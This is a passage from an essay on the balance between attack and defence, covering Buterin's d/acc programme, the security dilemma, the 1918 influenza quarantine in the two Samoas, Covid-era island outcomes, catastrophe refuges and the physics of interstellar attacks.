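But an enemy can copy inventions it couldn't have made itself. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with help from spies. Openness makes copying easier, so an open society may fund part of its enemy's progress as well as its own. Inventions also have to arrive in time to affect the conflict. Athens was far more inventive than Sparta and still lost the war between them in 404 BCE.

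The asymmetry between destroying and building also matters. Suppose an open society makes ten inventions for each one its enemy makes. The society is very safe if one new protection can answer each new means of attack, but it falls behind if each attack requires twenty protections because every kind of target needs its own. Deutsch's argument supports the claim that open societies discover things faster, but it doesn't show that protections will be among the first things they discover.

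### Buterin's programme for defensive technology

One proposal is to favour defenders by speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without giving more power to a central authority. Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, develops this idea in *d/acc*, which stands for "decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He first published the programme in 2023.

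Buterin thinks free societies do best where defence is easy. He expects places where defence is hard to go through a period of war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. He also rejects a general slowdown because whoever secretly keeps advancing will get ahead of those who stop, a problem that resembles the growth gap.

He imagines a pandemic in 2042. Cheap air testers detect the virus, filters clean the air in most buildings, and any modern hospital can make a vaccine from public instructions within weeks. The outbreak dies away although only 60% of people follow the basic advice. The arithmetic is plausible. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, and cleaner air halves that, the number falls to 1.5. If 60% of people then take precautions that stop them from spreading the virus, it falls to 0.6 and the outbreak shrinks. These defences would greatly reduce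 the damage from a released germ, though they wouldn't stop anyone from releasing one.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, credits Buterin's essay with combining many ideas that people often think are in tension. Buterin's programme still faces Olson and Zeckhauser's problem. An air filter protects everyone in the room, so each person has a reason to let somebody else buy it. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* compares fears about new weapons to old predictions that society would collapse when oil ran short. Few of those predictions came true. But people had a private reason to find other fuels as oil became expensive, whereas much of the benefit of stopping an epidemic goes to strangers.

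Some critics doubt that anyone can sort technologies into defensive and offensive ones. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes advanced AI systems as generally neutral between the two, with notable exceptions. *The dual-use gap* raises the question of who would receive the defensive benefits, since an attacker can use one method against many weak targets, while defence has to work in each place.

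*Beyond Defensive Technology* objects that defensive tools preserve whatever already exists, good or bad. Making an AI system harder to manipulate protects its users from criminals, but if a dictator uses the system to watch his subjects, it also protects him from them. This is a serious objection for an agent that wants to keep options open, because a perfectly defended tyranny is also a safe haven, and it may close off far more options than it protects.

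*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* suggests that the programme may not last, because it depends on people choosing to build the right things and honouring others who do, and they may stop once something else rewards them more. It also questions whether small groups can protect themselves independently. A household can run its own solar panels, for example, but only a large organisation can manufacture them.

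The objection that most impressed Buterin is that very powerful AI may be only a few years away, in which case speeding up defence won't be enough and governments will also have to slow down dangerous technology. His first answer is legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe. This would also reduce free-riding, because owners who neglected their security would have to pay for the harm this caused others.

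If liability proved too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only if three international bodies all signed a permit every week. The permit would apply to every chip or none, so the signatories could not favour one company or country. But any one of them could stop all the chips by refusing to sign, which creates the kind of central power the programme initially tried to avoid, and a considerable one.

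### When a haven frightens its neighbours

A haven's defences can make its neighbours less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. Missile defence is the standard example. Suppose a country's shield stops 90% of incoming missiles and its rival has 1,000. If the rival strikes first, 100 get through, which is still a catastrophe. If the country with the shield strikes first and destroys 950 on the ground, the rival can fire only 50, and five get through. The rival knows that the shield is therefore far more useful for attacking first than for surviving an attack. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against long-range missiles, partly for this reason.

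Wohlstetter accepted a similar point in *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine. He wrote that a force able to blunt a badly planned attack might suggest an intention to strike first, unless it could also survive a well-planned surprise attack and strike back, because its owner would then have no need to hurry.

*You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, the source of the Countryland example, concludes that the remedy is political, such as an alliance between Countryland and the neighbour that its walls had put at an advantage. It argues that peace comes more from statecraft than from invention, and that enthusiasts for defensive technology neglect the institutions that manage alliances and investigate threats. *Beyond Defensive Technology* suggests bunkers that would destroy themselves if their owner started an illegitimate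 war. Someone would have to decide which wars were illegitimate, and the paper doubts that anyone would accept such bunkers.

A haven's growth can frighten its rivals as much as its defences can. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* warns that if one party seems about to gain control of the world, the others have a reason to destroy it first, even if they are wrong about what it can do. A haven that grew faster than all its rivals could provoke this fear without threatening anybody. Foresight Institute would prefer many parties watching one another, each small compared with the rest. It recognises that this arrangement may break down if one party becomes nearly as large as the rest of the world combined, as Ryo's alliance would if it succeeded.

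Inspection can calm some of these fears. Suppose a haven has secretly filled five of its 50 warehouses with weapons for an attack. Inspectors who open ten at random have a 69% chance of finding at least one of the five. If the weapons are all in one warehouse, the chance is only 20%. Inspection is therefore better at ruling out a large army than a single deadly germ. Because inspectors can see what a haven has but not what it intends, inspection reassures neighbours most when the haven would need a long time to turn its defences into an attack.

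Inspectors may also learn where to strike. A haven that relies on concealment can't show them everything, but it may be able to prove the size of its forces without revealing where they are, for example by letting inspectors count the missile tubes on its submarines in port. Foresight Institute similarly proposes that evaluators confirm that an AI system meets agreed standards without learning how it works. These methods let a haven keep some secrets, provided its neighbours trust the inspectors and believe the inspection covers everything important.

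## How well do distance and isolation protect, on Earth and in space?

A haven far from its enemies may need fewer defences, because an attacker has to carry its forces over that distance. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Boulding introduced the loss-of-strength gradient, the rate at which a country's usable military power falls with distance from its base. *Risk Distance* (Demarest, Welch and Bartles, 2016) describes Boulding's simplest case, in which two countries lie on an endless straight line and each one's power declines along it.

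If a country's army has strength S at home and loses g for every kilometre it travels, it arrives at distance d with strength S − gd. For example, a lord whose army has a strength of 100 wants to conquer a town with a strength of 60 that lies 1,000 kilometres away. If the army loses 0.05 per kilometre, it arrives with 50 and fails to take the town. If a railway cuts the loss to 0.03, it arrives with 70 and wins. At the original loss rate, the army would also win if a forward base kept it at full strength for the first 600 kilometres, because it would arrive with 80.

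Boulding himself thought the gradient was becoming less important, because transport had become cheaper and there had been "an enormous increase in the range of the deadly projectile". Military Wiki cites a 2007 article in which K. Webb replies that such changes are temporary, and that air power hasn't permanently removed the need for ground forces near the target. Both can be right, because distance still protects much better against conquest than against destruction. A long-range missile can cross an ocean in about half an hour and explode with full force, but it can't occupy a town or collect its tolls.

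Some attacks don't weaken with distance. Malicious software works as well on the far side of the world as next door. A contagious germ may even do more damage the further it spreads, since every person it infects can infect others. A haven's safety from a germ depends less on its distance from the outbreak than on how many people arrive from there.

### The two Samoas

American Samoa and Western Samoa lie less than 50 kilometres apart, and in 1918 their people shared a language, a religion and many relatives. On 7 November the steamer *Talune* brought influenza to Apia, the capital of Western Samoa, which New Zealand then governed. According to an official commission's figures in New Zealand Herald's *Influenza Death-Roll* (1919), the population fell from 38,178 to 30,636 by the end of December, a loss of 7,542, and later deaths probably brought the total to 8,500, or about 22%. American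 Samoa had 8,058 people in the 1920 census and recorded no deaths from the pandemic. At Western Samoa's death rate, it would have lost about 1,800.

McLane (2013), in *Paradise Locked*, explains how American Samoa kept the disease out. John Poyer, the naval officer who governed the territory, read about the pandemic in the newspapers and ordered a quarantine without waiting for instructions from Washington. On 3 November a ship arrived from San Francisco after 14 people on board had fallen ill. Poyer's staff isolated two who were still sick, held the passengers bound for Western Samoa for five days, and kept everyone else on the ship. Nobody ashore caught the disease. Later that month, Western Samoa's governor sent a boat with mail. Poyer refused to let it land anything without quarantine, and it turned back.

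The navy had too few people to watch every beach, so the local chiefs organised patrols that stopped boats and sent them to the port. McLane thinks the quarantine would have failed without the chiefs, and that a single boat landing unnoticed could have ruined it. The territory also had few merchants to oppose the restrictions, which would have been much harder on a haven that depended on trade.

Light traffic also helped. American Samoa's port received 65 ships from overseas in 1913. If each ship had an independent 1% chance of bringing a disease ashore, a figure invented for illustration, a port receiving 60 ships a year would have a 55% chance of avoiding the disease that year, while a port receiving 300 would have a 5% chance. Two islands at the same distance from danger can therefore face very different risks.

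In *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (2008), McLeod, Baker and colleagues compared 11 places in the region. They counted a quarantine as strict if officials monitored all passengers and crew for at least a day before letting them land.

| Border control | Influenza deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|
| Strict | American Samoa 0, Tasmania 0.81, mainland Australia 2.4, New Caledonia under 10 |
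| Partial | Fiji 52, Tahiti 190 |
| None | New Zealand 7.4, Guam 45, Nauru 160, Western Samoa 220 |

The pattern is strong, but New Zealand had a fairly low death rate without systematic border control, so quarantine can't explain all the differences. McLeod and colleagues suggest that wealth, crowding and earlier immunity may also have mattered. In Western Samoa, food shortages and a lack of medical help made the epidemic worse. American Samoa's medical staff had offered to come, but Western Samoa's administration never accepted.

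Most of the strict quarantines only delayed the disease. Influenza reached mainland Australia in January 1919, Tasmania that August and New Caledonia in 1921. The delay may have saved lives because the virus had become milder by then, though the evidence for this is limited. Elsewhere, according to *Back to the Future*, most maritime quarantines failed because they began too late or let through infected people without symptoms.

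### Islands and borders during Covid-19

Islands also did better than other places in the first two years of Covid-19. Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, compared excess deaths (deaths above the number expected from earlier trends) in 193 jurisdictions during 2020 and 2021. After adjusting for age, they found 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people on islands and 194.3 elsewhere. The longer an island kept its borders closed to foreign arrivals, the fewer excess deaths it tended to have, but places with land borders showed no such pattern.

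This link weakened when Boyd and colleagues accounted for government corruption, which suggests that good administration explains part of the islands' success. They found no consistent link between border closures and economic growth, so isolation may have done less economic harm than many people feared.

Five jurisdictions that explicitly tried to exclude or eliminate the virus averaged 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 people than expected, while all the others averaged 166.5 more. The group is small, and besides border controls, all five used masks widely and all except Taiwan used lockdowns. One of the five was China, which has 14 neighbours and more than 22,000 kilometres of land border. Baum and Adams (2022), in *Pandemic Refuges*, conclude from China and Western Australia that a refuge doesn't have to be an island. By 18 January 2022, Western Australia had 0.34 official Covid deaths per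 100,000 people, compared with 25.48 in the Australian state of Victoria.

But isolation only gives people time, and its value depends on how they use it. Australia and New Zealand vaccinated most of their people before letting the virus spread widely. China ended its restrictions abruptly in December 2022, when many of its oldest people had not had a booster, and the virus reached most of the population within about two months. Similarly, the landowner who delayed clearing her forest gained nothing from waiting unless a survey arrived.

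### What a refuge can outlast

Some researchers have asked whether refuges could help humanity survive a catastrophe much worse than Covid-19. Beckstead (2014) concludes in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* that they would decide the outcome in very few cases. A special refuge matters only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover in a way that survivors outside could not.

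In an invented example, a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening, a refuge has a 50% chance of surviving it, and its survivors would make the difference in 2% of the cases where it survives. The refuge then has a one in 10,000 chance of being decisive. Someone who gives great weight to all future generations might still think it worth building.

The table follows Beckstead's analysis of what would happen in each case.

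| Threat | What a refuge could do |
|---|---|
| Earthquake or hurricane | Save lives locally, but humanity would survive without it |
| Severe pandemic | Keep the disease out, though remote peoples might survive too |
| Nuclear war, large asteroid or supervolcano | Protect people and food through the years of poor harvests |
| Nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst | Little, because the damage to the environment would last too long |
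| Hostile AI or alien invasion | Little, because a powerful enemy could find and destroy it |

Many places already serve as refuges. Switzerland has shelters for its whole population, with food for about four and a half months. A nuclear submarine can keep more than 100 people under water for over 90 days. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live without modern supplies, and a pandemic would have difficulty reaching all of them unless somebody deliberately spread it to them. Beckstead thinks a special refuge would be most useful for keeping skilled people, food and tools together in one well-organised group, because scattered survivors might have all of these but be unable to coordinate.

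Beckstead's distinction between accidents and enemies is especially important for Ryo's safe islands. People in a remote valley with enough food can survive a volcanic eruption, but an attacker who wants everyone dead can search for the valley, and may have decades to find it. Other survivors are a danger too. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, consider refuges that could operate without any contact with the surface, partly to protect against hungry or hostile people outside. Such a refuge would have to make its own food, perhaps by chemical synthesis, and get rid of waste heat through rock, groundwater or ice.

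An ordinary country might be a more practical refuge. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, ranked 20 island states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders. They scored each one in nine areas, including location, population and resources, because a country that has to rebuild an advanced society needs more than isolation. According to New Zealand Geographic's *Aotearoa’s ark*, Australia came first, closely followed by New Zealand and then Iceland, with the rest well behind. A later ranking by researchers in New Zealand used 14 factors, and Newswise reports that it put the same three countries at the top, followed by Japan and Cuba.

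Boyd and Wilson acknowledge that they didn't examine how quickly each country could close its borders, which was decisive in Samoa. They also ask whether a smaller island such as Tasmania would be a better choice, and how the inhabitants would feel about their country being chosen. A ranking for one threat may be misleading for another. Australia is well placed to keep out a germ, but it hosts military facilities that an enemy of the United States might attack in a nuclear war. *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight‐reducing catastrophes* (Boyd and Wilson, 2022) shifts the focus to food and industry, and proposes southern islands that could keep working after trade had stopped and the sky had darkened.

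Distance might be almost useless against mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of molecules that are mirror images of those in ordinary life. Some biologists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise them. If the bacteria spread through soil and air, they could eventually reach even the most remote islands. *Last Line of Defense* proposes sealed shelters against them, but its author thinks most effort should go into making sure nobody releases them.

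### Attacks across interstellar distances

Settlements on other worlds would be far more isolated than any island. The nearest star after the Sun is about 4.2 light years away, and the Voyager 1 probe would take about 75,000 years to get there at its present speed. No germ or army could cross that distance by accident. People spread over many star systems would also be hard to eliminate, since survivors could resettle lost sites, as in Levins's model.

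A distant haven might have years of warning before an attack. If it sees the launch, its warning time is the attacker's travel time minus the time that light needs to cover the same distance, or d/v − d/c, where v is the attacker's speed and c is the speed of light. For an attack from 4.2 light years away:

| Attacker's speed | Travel time | Longest possible warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the speed of light | 420 years | 416 years |
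| 50% | 8.4 years | 4.2 years |
| 99% | 4.24 years | About two weeks |

If the haven misses the launch of an object travelling at half the speed of light and first sees it at Neptune's distance, the haven has only about four hours before the object arrives.

Speed also makes small objects very destructive. The energy of a moving mass m is

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

At half the speed of light, the Lorentz factor γ is about 1.155, so one kilogram carries 1.39 × 10¹⁶ joules of kinetic energy. That is about 3.3 megatons of TNT, or roughly 220 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. An object of about 30,000 tonnes at the same speed would carry about 100 million megatons, a common estimate for the energy of the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs.

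This is ordinary physics, but it doesn't show that such weapons would be cheap or practical. The attacker has to supply all the energy. Even a perfectly efficient launcher would use more than an hour of the world's present electricity output for a single kilogram, and nobody knows how to build one. Air would probably stop a one-kilogram object high above the ground, so it would do much less damage to a city than a 3.3-megaton bomb exploding nearby, but a habitat in open space has no atmosphere to protect it.

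The object also has to survive the journey. Hitting a dust grain of a millionth of a gram at half the speed of light would release as much energy as 3.3 kilograms of TNT. A defender that knew the object's path in time might spread dust along it.

A planet can't change course to avoid a weapon, and astronomers can predict its position many years ahead. But hitting the Earth from the nearest star would be like hitting a two-centimetre coin from more than 60,000 kilometres away, so the weapon would probably need to steer on the way. A movable habitat is a harder target. If it changed its speed by one metre per second, it would be more than 31,000 kilometres from its expected position after a year. Many small habitats that moved unpredictably might be safer than one rich planet, although their inhabitants would have to give up the planet's air and gravity.

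Retaliation would be slow and uncertain. The object's final path would show the direction it came from, but it could have changed course, or a third party could have launched it from someone else's territory. Even if the victim knew that the attacker lived 100 light years away, and both sides had weapons that travel at half the speed of light, a victim that fired back only when hit would strike the attacker 400 years after the original launch. An attacker that values each year at 99% of the one before would give that punishment less than 2% of its full weight, compared with about 13% for its gain from the attack, which would arrive after 200 years. Retaliation across such distances would deter only agents that give substantial weight to events centuries away.

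### Would settling space bring peace or conflict?

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, the outcome could be peaceful, with whoever first holds them keeping them indefinitely. New weapons eventually overcame earlier defences such as castles and trenches. But a civilisation that had already discovered nearly every possible technology would have few new weapons left to invent, so the balance between attack and defence might stop changing. MacAskill considers this future plausible but doesn't claim to have shown that defence would win.

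Some physical considerations support him on conquest. An invader has to slow down on arrival and can use only what it brought, while the defenders may have the whole energy output of a star. In Boulding's terms, the loss of strength over such a distance would be enormous.

Distance might protect less well against destruction, because the technology that makes it easy to settle other star systems could also make it easy to bombard them. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small craft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies. If settlers could collect that much energy, attackers could too. Assuming perfect efficiency, about seven seconds of the Sun's output could launch a one-kilogram object at half the speed of light towards each of 200 billion stars.

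Émile Torres and Daniel Deudney expect expansion into space to cause conflict. In "Space Colonization and Suffering Risks" (2018), Torres argues that scattered settlers would develop different bodies, cultures and political aims, and would have good reasons to fear one another. No central government could keep the peace, because messages and police would take too long to arrive. Torres also doubts that threats of retaliation would deter attacks, and concludes that people should delay colonising space for as long as possible.

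Deudney, a political scientist, is more concerned with our own solar system. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he argues that large settlements there would make catastrophic war more likely. One danger is that anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth may also learn to push one towards it. Deflecting an asteroid is already partly possible. In 2022 the American spacecraft DART hit the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about 33 minutes. Aiming an asteroid at a planet would be much harder, and no one has tried.

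Part of the disagreement is about distance. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, and a spacecraft usually takes months, so rivals in the solar system could threaten one another almost as directly as states on Earth do. Deudney could be right that settling the solar system is dangerous, and MacAskill that settlements around other stars would be secure. But settlers would have to get through the dangerous stage first, and a war near Earth could prevent them from ever reaching the stars.

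Torres's disagreement with MacAskill is harder to resolve. It depends on whether settlements could survive deliberate destruction, and on whether anyone would want to destroy neighbours whose territory they could never use. Fear could be motive enough, since a civilisation might attack a harmless neighbour that could become dangerous before the next message arrived. If dispersed settlements were nearly impossible to wipe out, this fear would be weaker and an attack would be more likely to leave survivors who could retaliate. Nobody has evidence about how such civilisations would behave, and historical wars involved states close enough to march on one another.

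### Who would benefit from secure borders?

Even if defence did win, the peace might be very unequal. MacAskill points out that if settlers kept whatever they reached first, the groups with the most power at the start could hold nearly all the resources for good. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Trade and gifts could change the distribution later, but latecomers would have little to offer in exchange.

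A small head start could be decisive if everyone set out from Earth at the same speed, because craft that left a year earlier would reach every star a year earlier. But a group that left later with better engines could arrive first. If one group leaves now at 50% of the speed of light and another leaves ten years later at 60%, the second overtakes the first after 30 light years. Almost all the galaxy's stars are further away. A group might therefore do better to wait for faster craft, unless it feared that rivals would use the delay to stop it from leaving.

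That fear already has some basis. A Forethought podcast discusses whether SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country could use this lead to shut rivals out of space. Rivals might respond by jamming or hacking its systems, or attacking its launch sites. On this view, the contest for space could be decided on the ground, where launch sites are easy targets and defence has no special advantage.

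Strong defences would also protect tyrannies. On Earth, a dictator may lose power because he dies, his subjects rebel or a foreign army invades. MacAskill argues that advanced technology could remove all three dangers. A ruler might live indefinitely, and could design citizens who sincerely supported him. This is speculative, but if it happened, people in neighbouring star systems might see it and have no way to help.

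Perfect security would also weaken the insurance argument for sparing the weak, since a tyrant whom nobody could attack would have no reason to fear meeting someone stronger. For an agent that wants to keep options open, the best arrangement may therefore be one in which conquest is very difficult but people can still leave. Distance makes both conquest and leaving harder. A prisoner fleeing a star system would need a spacecraft and might have to travel for years, whereas a boat may be enough to escape an island.
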